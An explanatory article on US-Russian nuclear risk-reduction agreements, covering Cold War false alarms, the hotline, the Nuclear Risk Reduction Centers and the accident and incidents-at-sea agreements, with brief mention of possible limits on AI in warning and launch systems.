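# US-Russian nuclear risk-reduction agreements, artificial intelligence, and extension to other nuclear-armed states

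## How a nuclear war could start by mistake, and what the agreements try to prevent

The United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Since 1963 they have made agreements meant to keep either from starting an unintended nuclear war. Under these agreements the two governments maintain a direct line between their leaders, warn each other of missile tests, staff offices that exchange official notices day and night, and follow rules for warships and aircraft that meet at close range. Specialists call these steps risk-reduction measures because they make unintended nuclear use less likely without limiting the number of weapons. The first followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Diplomats and researchers now discuss adding limits on artificial intelligence in the systems that carry warnings and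 launch orders, and making similar agreements with China and other nuclear-armed states.

An inadvertent nuclear war is one that begins through false warning, accident, unauthorized action or misreading rather than a plan to attack. None has happened, so the evidence on how one might begin comes from near misses, most of them during the Cold War. Historians have had to piece several of these together from declassified papers and participants' accounts given decades later.

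### Routes to an unintended war

False warning is the best-documented danger. Both countries run early-warning systems of satellites and radars to detect missile launches, and both systems have reported attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike because data from a launch drill had reached the live displays. One congressional investigator told UPI (2019) that compared with the attack on the screens, "Pearl Harbor was a Sunday picnic." Duty officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter of the "tremendous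 danger" of such an error. He had reason to worry, because when one side readies its forces in response to a false alarm, the other can see the preparations without knowing what prompted them.

Three more alarms followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, with a different cause. NORAD's computers continually sent other command posts test messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failing chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to a declassified official account held by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, staff recognized the May error as an anomaly and took no action. The 3 June alarm lasted about thirty minutes, and technicians then modified the computer program to recognize the error if it recurred. When it did, three days later, the modified program did not identify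 it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines, though no aircraft taxied or took off. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, records that staff contained this alarm before it led to an emergency conference call like the one set off by the 3 June alarm.

One of the false alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. A phone call woke him with news of a large Soviet attack, and he was preparing to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. He later said he had let his wife sleep because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to 9 November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely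 because the White House memorandum places that alarm in the early morning.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the system's designers had not allowed for. It is hard to judge how close this came to war. Petrov's job was only to report, and the commanders above him would probably have wanted radar confirmation before they acted.

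Six weeks later, in November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, now the standard example of a misread exercise. They rehearsed, on paper and over the radio, the steps by which the alliance would move from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A secret review for the American president in 1990 concluded that the danger had been real. Some historians who have since worked in Eastern European archives doubt that the Soviet leadership ever expected an attack. Even if they are right, Soviet forces responded to a drill by making nuclear weapons readier to use, and Western governments understood this only afterwards.

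Accidents can also happen without any enemy action. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in one of them. Such an explosion would be a national catastrophe at any time, but during a crisis, with communications down and a city or base destroyed, leaders might mistake it for the start of an attack.

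Examples of the two remaining routes both occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis. Near Cuba, American destroyers were dropping practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain could not reach Moscow and ordered the torpedo made ready, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Other veterans have disputed parts of this story, but few dispute that the crew could have fired without a code from Moscow, which is the problem of unauthorized launch. The same day, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft got lost and strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters rose to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to bring it home. The fighters did not meet, but if they had, a navigation error could have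 led to a clash between the two countries' forces with nuclear weapons already in the air.

### The minutes available

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, the half hour Brzezinski had in mind. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes if the submarine is close to the target country's coast.

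A leader gets only part of that time. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within a minute or so of launch. Officers then take two or three minutes to judge whether the signal is genuine, and several more to bring the leader and senior advisers onto a call and brief them. After the leader decides, an order to fire needs time to reach the launch crews and pass their checks, and the missiles must leave their silos before the incoming warheads arrive. The actual procedures are secret, so these are rough public estimates. Together, these steps leave an American president perhaps ten minutes to decide during an ICBM attack, and very few or none if an SLBM is fired from nearby. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes. Radar, the best independent check on a satellite warning, cannot detect ICBM warheads until they rise above the horizon, ten minutes or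 more into the flight. Petrov had to give his answer before radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

The deadline applies only to a leader who intends to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning. Missile silos are in fixed locations that the enemy already knows, so a leader who waits may lose the missiles inside them. Supporters argue that the option discourages a first strike, because an attacker cannot count on destroying those missiles in the ground. Critics reply that submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later, so a country with good submarines gains little from launching quickly and risks answering a computer fault with a real attack. The United States keeps the option but stated in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it does not rely on it. In Russia's published doctrine, one of the conditions for nuclear use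 is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. Russia also keeps a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States does, which makes the argument for waiting less persuasive in Moscow.

The shortage of time also affects how useful an agreement is. A hotline call uses up some of the ten minutes, but notice given the day before a missile test uses up none. Advance notice guards against operators misidentifying real launches, as happened with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. It could not have prevented the alarms of 1979, 1980 or September 1983, because no missile had been launched. When a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, a leader needs a second source of information that does not have the same fault.

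### Risk reduction and arms limitation

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, describes risk reduction in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) as exchanges of information, constraints on operations and openness about forces, all less formal than arms control. Its examples include hotlines and launch notifications. Arms limitation treaties cap the number of weapons, so each side needs a way to count what the other has. According to the service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the hotline came first, and talks on limits began only after the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in long-range forces. The treaties that followed helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers.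 Those cuts did little about false warnings, because a country can dismantle half its warheads and still be just as exposed to a failed computer chip.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last of the limitation treaties. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, and it let inspectors count the warheads on a missile at short notice (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so in September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one year after it ended if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump at first said this sounded "like a good idea",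 but in January 2026 he told an interviewer that "if it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called that day for a new and "modernized" treaty. Moscow had received no formal answer to Putin's offer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) states that Trump "turned down" the offer, and in effect he did. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision, arguing that Putin offered no verification and had blocked inspections since 2022. The objection has some force, since the State Department thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. American officials also argued that the old limits made no sense while China's arsenal was growing. Russia has since said that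 it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does. When asked in February about an informal understanding to that effect, an American official replied, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). By December 2026 no negotiations on a replacement had begun, although the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

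New START did contain some risk-reduction measures. Its text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), required a side whose actions might look ambiguous to take steps such as giving advance information about increased readiness. That duty lapsed with the treaty, as did the regular exchange of data about each other's forces. The notices of missile launches and bomber exercises did not lapse, because they fall under separate agreements. The United States had also kept sending these notices after June 2023, when it began to withhold New START notifications in response to Russia's suspension. A government that tests a missile has an interest in making sure nobody mistakes the test for an attack, even when relations are bad.

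### The agreements from 1963 to 2000

Most of the agreements address one of the dangers described above. In the table, "in force" means that neither government has announced an end to the agreement. There is little public evidence that the agreements in force are currently being used.

| Year | Agreement | Main duty | Operating in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline (upgraded under agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988) | Keep a direct link between the two leaders | Yes |
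| 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Report at once any accident or unexplained incident that could cause a nuclear explosion | In force |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Avoid dangerous maneuvers by ships and aircraft | In force |
| 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | Consult urgently if nuclear war threatens | In force |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Staff an office in each capital to exchange notices | Yes |
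| 1988 | Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement | Give at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and SLBM launches | Yes |
| 1989 | Dangerous Military Activities Agreement | Avoid border incursions, hazardous use of lasers and interference with command networks | In force |
| 1989 | Strategic Exercises Agreement | Give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | In force; American notices confirmed for 2024 |
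| 1994 | Detargeting pledge | Stop aiming strategic missiles at each other | Political pledge that neither side can verify |
| 2000 | Joint early-warning center | Share missile-warning data at a site in Moscow | No; it never opened |
| 2000 | Memorandum on missile-launch notifications | Give notice of most ballistic-missile and space launches | No; never put into practice |

The strongest official evidence covers only two of the agreements. The US State Department's annual compliance report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), states that the United States was still sending notices under the 1988 launch agreement and the 1989 exercise agreement, and that both "remain in force independent of New START". The report covers 2024 and has no chapter on Russia's conduct under the hotline, accident or naval agreements. This omission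 suggests that Washington had no violation it wished to publicize, but it does not prove that the procedures work. The best evidence for 2026 is that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notification and to crisis communication with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service.

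## The hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow have two permanent channels for nuclear dangers. The leaders' hotline is for emergencies, while the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, carry mostly routine notices. One set of equipment could serve both channels, and the 1987 agreement on the centers called for the same type that the hotline used. The argument for separate channels is that a leader's message signals that something is seriously wrong, and it would lose some of its force if it arrived among hundreds of notices about inspections and bomber bases.

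### A written line between the leaders

According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, first suggested to American officials in 1958 that they set up a direct line to Moscow. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted President Kennedy to offer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a telephone link at their Vienna meeting in June 1961, but nobody raised it there. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962. Talks at the Geneva disarmament conference then stalled until the Cuban missile crisis that October gave both governments a reason to finish them.

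By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, they had replaced the proposed telephone with a teleprinter, a machine that sends and prints typed text. The red telephone familiar from films was never part of the system. Officials worried that leaders talking by telephone might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or commit themselves too quickly, and that an interpreter's mistake could make any of this worse. Writing gave each side time to think and to translate properly.

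The 1963 *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the Aerospace Corporation has reprinted with an official American history, is very short. Each government must keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its own leader. It gives no list of events that justify using the line, only the phrase "time of emergency". American diplomats had argued in December 1962 that such a list was neither necessary nor desirable.

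An annex sets out the technical arrangements. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages between operators and took over if the cable failed. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the receiving side did the translating. The two governments exchanged four sets of teleprinters free of charge so that both alphabets could be printed. The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each embassy delivered the tapes needed to decode its own government's messages, which let the two sides communicate secretly without revealing the ciphers they used elsewhere. Moscow paid for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, Washington paid for the cable between Washington and London, and they shared the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

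The hotline's original cable ran across half of Europe and was easy to cut. In 1971 a working group drawn from the two delegations to the arms-limitation talks negotiated a move to satellites, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984). The *Annex to the Agreement* of 1971, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, required the old circuits to stay in service until the satellite circuits worked and both sides agreed to close the old ones. The 1984 agreement added equipment for sending images, such as maps. Simon and Simon report that later upgrades added e-mail, chat and video. The popular history site We Are The Mighty, in *today in military history us soviet hotline is agreed upon*, dates the e-mail system to 2008.

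Operators constantly test the line by exchanging harmless text, so that they discover a broken circuit before anyone needs it. Today In History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers* repeats the usual account, in which they did so every hour, with the Americans sending passages from Shakespeare or an encyclopedia and the Soviets replying with pages from a dictionary or *Pravda*. These details come from popular retellings.

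### The hotline in two Middle East wars

For almost four years the hotline carried little except tests and, according to *Hot Line* on the private website The Liberty Incident, New Year's greetings. The first substantive message came from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that it reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, a few hours after the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The American terminal turned out to be in the Pentagon, so the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have the line extended to the White House.

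According to the time stamps preserved with Johnson (1967), *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, President Johnson approved his answer at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow had it at 8:59. The exchange took an hour. Transmitting the reply took two minutes of that, and translation, discussion and drafting took nearly all the rest. On 8 June, Kosygin sent a message at 9:48 a.m., and a quick translation was not ready until 10:28, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Better equipment could do little to shorten these delays. A president with ten minutes to decide whether a missile attack is real could not count on such a written exchange. The hotline is more useful in the hours or days beforehand, when leaders can still correct a misunderstanding that might lead to an alert.

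Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and Simon and Simon have examined each one. The most useful concerned the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and about the American aircraft heading to the scene. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the aircraft for an intervention in the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

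A complaint from Johnson two days earlier had a more mixed result. Egypt had accused the United States of joining in the Israeli attacks, and Soviet newspapers had repeated the charge. Johnson replied over the hotline that "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials then asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American aircraft had taken part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, and American diplomats kept working to refute the accusation.

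On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, a Soviet ally, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that unless they stopped, Moscow would take necessary actions, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson made no threat in return, told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire, and asked for Soviet help in reaching the Syrian government. The fighting stopped that day. Simon and Simon mainly credit calm decisions in Washington, and conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation. Behind-the-scenes diplomacy could not keep up with the hotline. A Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but by the time they met, the answer no longer mattered. On 6 June, the Soviet leadership's message had been sent about ten hours after they decided on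 it.

The official American history is more favorable, stating that the link "has proved its worth" and citing the prevention of misunderstandings about American fleet movements. The two judgments are easy to reconcile, because Kosygin and Johnson did well when one had a fact the other needed but badly when they tried to bargain.

In October 1973, during the next Arab-Israeli war, the most dangerous message appears to have been sent outside the hotline. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained over the hotline that Israel had broken a cease-fire. His message arrived at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon answered at 1:10 p.m., according to the notes to Brezhnev (1973), *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. The following night Brezhnev proposed that the two countries enforce the cease-fire together and warned that he might otherwise have to consider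 acting alone. The archival copy of this second message, Brezhnev (1973), *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, comes from the file of exchanges between the Soviet ambassador and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and has no hotline marking, unlike the previous day's message.

Nixon wanted a "firm reaction" to what he considered a thinly disguised threat (Nixon Foundation, 2014). His advisers put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. Nixon's explanation went to the Pentagon for transmission over the hotline at about 1 a.m. on 27 October, some two days later. He wrote that Brezhnev's phrases "are serious words and were taken seriously here in Washington" (Nixon, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). The delay was probably deliberate, because American officials wanted Moscow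 to notice the alert and prompt reassurance would have weakened its effect. The historian Sergei Radchenko argues from newer documents that Soviet behavior was simply bad crisis management (*Brezhnev and Nixon*, 2018). If he is right, an unclear letter helped to set off a worldwide alert while both leaders had a working hotline.

### From the Nunn-Warner plan to the 1987 agreement

US Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, wanted a system that would operate before leaders reached that stage. In 1983 their working group proposed centers that would "maintain a 24 hour watch" on events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Staff in both countries would have exchanged information about actions the other side might misread, stayed in close contact if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and discussed each country's nuclear forces and its doctrine for using them. The Pentagon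 meanwhile recommended a more modest step, adding a fax capability to the existing hotline. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) is the fullest history of the centers.

The false alarm and the NATO exercise of late 1983 added to the pressure. In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in November 1985 to let experts study the idea. The experts met twice in 1986, formal talks took place in January and May 1987, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September.

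The two governments had agreed to much less than the senators proposed. The centers would transmit notices but would not discuss doctrine or handle incidents. According to the official account published with the US State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987), neither government intended them to have "a crisis management role". Reagan's directive setting up the American office, White House (1988), also ruled out such a role and specified that the office would not replace any existing channel.

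Accounts differ on who narrowed the plan. Several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of cutting it back to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. CIA reports from the time suggest that the Soviet side was responsible. According to these reports, American negotiators proposed various roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. Gottemoeller and Zhukov present both versions and give more weight to the CIA's. The CIA's analysts had the advantage of writing during the talks, but they saw them from the American side. A Soviet refusal to cover non-nuclear exercises also explains only why the centers began with a short list of notices, not why they had no part in crises. Reagan's directive suggests that his administration was content with that result.

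Some of the plan's supporters had expected something similar. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, both members of the Nunn-Warner group, wrote in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and take place before a crisis. A 1987 National Academies study concluded that such centers might be better at avoiding crises than managing them.

The agreement has no end date, and either country can leave with 12 months' written notice. Representatives of the centers must meet at least once a year. At first the centers had to carry only two kinds of notice, both about missile launches and already required under the agreements of 1971 and 1972. Two clauses that allow other messages proved more important than this original list. Article 2 lets the parties change the list "as relevant new agreements are reached", so negotiators working on a new treaty can use the existing link instead of building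 another. The first protocol lets either side send anything else it chooses as a gesture of good will.

### How a notice travels

When the United States has a missile test to announce, the agency responsible supplies the details, and officials enter them in a format the two governments settled in advance. No senior official has to approve the wording, because the governments approved this kind of notice when they made the agreement. The text then goes to the American center in the State Department, where staff are on duty day and night.

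With the original equipment, according to the second protocol of 1987, the American operator next typed a message to the Russian operator on a separate coordination line, and they checked that both ends were ready. A security device scrambled the document by mixing it with random data from a floppy disk. As with the hotline, each embassy supplied the other country's center with key material. The document then went by fax through an American-backed Intelsat satellite or a Soviet Statsionar satellite at 4,800 bits per second, roughly a page a minute.

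A notice from Washington arrived at the Russian Defense Ministry in English, and Russian staff had to translate it and send it to the commanders concerned. Notices from Moscow arrive in Russian, and State Department staff immediately translate them and distribute them to the relevant American agencies. The protocols contain no separate rule about receipts, but operators can confirm on the coordination line that a document has arrived, and in the original system a printer kept a record of their exchanges. Such a confirmation proves that the other center has the document, but not that the officer watching a radar screen has been told.

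The procedures have changed less than the equipment. Scanned files replaced faxes in the mid-1990s. In October 2013, the two foreign ministers signed an update that replaced the encrypted fax lines with encrypted digital ones and let the centers use commercial communications channels. The update also removed the references to floppy disks, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact*.

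### What the centers have carried

In its first year the American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under two new agreements, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the 1988 agreement on launch notices. Under New START the two countries exchanged more than 25,000. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, these reported such things as the removal of individual missiles from duty and the locations of heavy bombers. Jody Daniel, the American center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures for the last six years before Russia suspended the treaty:

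| Year | New START notices received from Russia | New START notices sent to Russia |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but both governments sent more notices that year than in 2021. Their officials kept reporting missile and bomber movements to each other while Russian leaders made veiled nuclear threats.

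The American center also works with many other countries. In 2022 it handled about 5,000 notices, roughly two-fifths of them under New START and about half under two agreements on conventional forces in Europe. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much the United States and Russia tell each other about nuclear weapons.

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that the centers would also handle cyber incidents, to help prevent misunderstandings in cyberspace. A government that found hostile software in its power grid or military networks could ask about it, or explain its own conduct, over a link that both sides already trusted. The United States also exchanges cyber notices with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It first used that arrangement in late 2020 to report the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into government networks through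 a widely used software product. Cyber notices are rare, and Daniel's figures include only 26 of both kinds between 2017 and 2022. In 2021 the American office became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a name that better describes its work.

Most of the bilateral traffic ended in 2023, when both governments stopped sending New START notices. The 2022 figures list only two other US-Russian treaties separately, both old agreements on underground nuclear explosions, which together produced 16 notices. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement are not listed separately, so their number is hard to determine. Launch notices, maintenance messages and American notices of bomber exercises continue, and cyber notices remain possible.

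Daniel said in 2023 that staff checked the line with human contact every two hours, or about 4,400 times a year. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, also confirmed that the two sides regularly tested their channels. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the centers nor the hotline came out of a formal treaty. New START's expiry did not change the legal status of either.

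Still, an office that mainly tests its own equipment may struggle to keep its staff and influence. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko, speaking for himself and not for the government, called the continued exchange of launch notices "essential" (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*). Traffic would grow again if the two countries reached a new agreement, but at the end of September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).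 The same words appear in the preamble to the 1987 agreement. Adding a new kind of notice would take a further agreement under Article 2.

### The message of 11 September 2001

The centers' best-known message followed the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and did not concern a treaty. American forces had gone to DEFCON 3, the same level as in October 1973. Russian intelligence would probably notice, and Moscow might have wondered what Washington was preparing to do. The usual link between the two militaries, which ran through the Pentagon, was not working after one of the hijacked aircraft hit the building.

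Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, therefore used the center in his own building to tell Moscow that the United States had moved to DEFCON 3. The message continued: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." No agreement required him to send it, but he could because the link was already running and the 1987 protocol lets either side send what it likes. The text also went straight to the Russian Defense Ministry, whose officers were the most likely to worry about an American alert.

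The message's effect is less certain. Moscow would probably have reached the right conclusion without it, since relations were fairly good and television coverage showed why American forces were on alert. President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush, and he offered help. Such a message would be more valuable if the cause of an alert were hidden, as it would be after a cyberattack or a false warning, and if the two governments already expected the worst of each other. But Russian officers would then also have more reason to suspect a trick, and no communications link can rule that out.

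### Have the centers worked?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers "have been effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculations or misunderstandings". Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, so she knows the system well and has reason to think highly of it. She and Zhukov concede there is "little public evidence" linking the centers to the absence of an accidental nuclear war.

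More time will not solve this problem. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so researchers cannot compare years with wars and years without them. A 2023 National Academies report that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite makes the same point about nuclear risk in general. The two countries also avoided nuclear war without the centers for the 25 years between the Cuban crisis and the 1987 agreement. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, people ended the danger by checking or doubting their own equipment. Successes are also hard to see, because a notice that goes astray may become a famous near miss, but nobody writes about one that prevents confusion.

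Gottemoeller and Zhukov rely on a comparison between the message of 2001 and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the early-warning crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear forces went on alert. They think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the center is in the Defense Ministry, but the notice would still have had to get from the center to the radar crews, and a document can get lost within one ministry as easily as between two. Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show how often the centers prevent mistakes.

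Their claim is strongest as a claim about delivering messages. The two governments have exchanged tens of thousands of notices, kept the link open through a war in Europe and tested it every two hours. There is much less evidence about what happens after a notice arrives, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that any reduction in risk "depends on who reads the messages and how they react". They suggest measuring how quickly each center translates routine messages and passes them on. The two governments could also send an unannounced practice message and time how long it takes to reach the officers on duty at an early-warning station. This would test the part of the system that failed in 1995, though it would not prove that the centers have prevented a war.

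## Rules for nuclear accidents and for encounters between armed forces

The hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are channels for communication. Other agreements set out what the two governments must report and how their forces must behave when they meet. The main ones cover nuclear accidents (1971), encounters at sea (1972), consultation in a crisis (1973) and dangerous military activities (1989). Since 2015 the two militaries have also opened lines of communication for the wars in Syria and, later, Ukraine.

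### The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971

American and Soviet negotiators worked on preventing nuclear accidents from leading to war alongside their first talks on limiting strategic weapons. Early conversations showed that both sides worried about accidental war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which reprints the agreement. The two governments signed it on 30 September 1971, eight months before they agreed on any weapons limits. Articles 1 to 5 set out their obligations.

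| Article | Duty | When it applies | Left to each government's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use | At all times | What improvements are necessary |
| 2 | Notify the other side immediately; the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might explode | Whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
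| 3 | Notify immediately | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications | Whether the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 4 | Notify in advance | A planned missile launch will go beyond national territory toward the other country | How far in advance to give notice |
| 5 | Act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Whether to send information or ask for it |

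Article 1 sets no standard and provides for no inspections, so neither government can check whether the other has kept its promise. Under Article 2, the duty to notify can apply even if a weapon does not explode. The 1961 accident over North Carolina would have met the first condition, because one of the two bombs came close to exploding, but it is less clear that it would have met the second. American officials could have decided that nobody in Moscow would mistake a plane crash in quiet times for an act of war, and said nothing. In a crisis, they would have had to notify Moscow of the same crash within minutes. The government with the damaged weapon has to guess how the incident looks to officials in the other capital, who may have seen only part of it.

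Article 3 is the most relevant to the false alarms of the Cold War, but it covers them poorly. It does apply to the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which Russian radar crews could not identify. But the alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose inside NORAD's own computers, and a lawyer could argue that they involved neither the unidentified objects nor the interference that the article covers.

A government that obeys Article 3 also has to admit to its adversary that its warning system may be failing, which it might hesitate to do in a crisis. But the notice gives an adversary that did not cause the problem a chance to say so. Written exchanges are slow, so such a notice would be better suited to a satellite that has been silent for hours than to a sudden alarm. The article already covers warning systems and their communications, which makes it an obvious starting point for new duties concerning AI.

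The duty in Article 4 is the firmest, since a government does not have to decide that a launch is risky before reporting it. But the Soviet Union could fire a test missile thousands of miles, from its European territory to the Kamchatka peninsula, without having to notify anyone, because the missile would not cross a border. The 1988 launch agreement closed this gap.

Article 5 gives each side a right to ask questions but does not oblige the other to answer. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The agreement has no end date, no verification and no withdrawal clause, and the two governments consult only when both want to. France and Britain made their own accident agreements with Moscow later in the 1970s. There is no public list of notices under Articles 2 and 3, so outsiders cannot tell whether either government has ever sent one.

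### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, aircraft passed dangerously close, and crews on both sides made threatening runs at the other's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner, then secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Warner was later one of the two senators behind the plan for risk reduction centers.

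Ships that meet must remain "well clear" of each other (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). They must not disrupt the other side's formations or maneuver in busy shipping lanes. A ship shadowing another must stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Captains may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must use the greatest caution when approaching, and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Ships operating close together use international signals and warn each other when submarines are exercising nearby. As a rule, each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test that ends in the ocean. A protocol added in 1973 forbids simulated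 attacks on nonmilitary ships.

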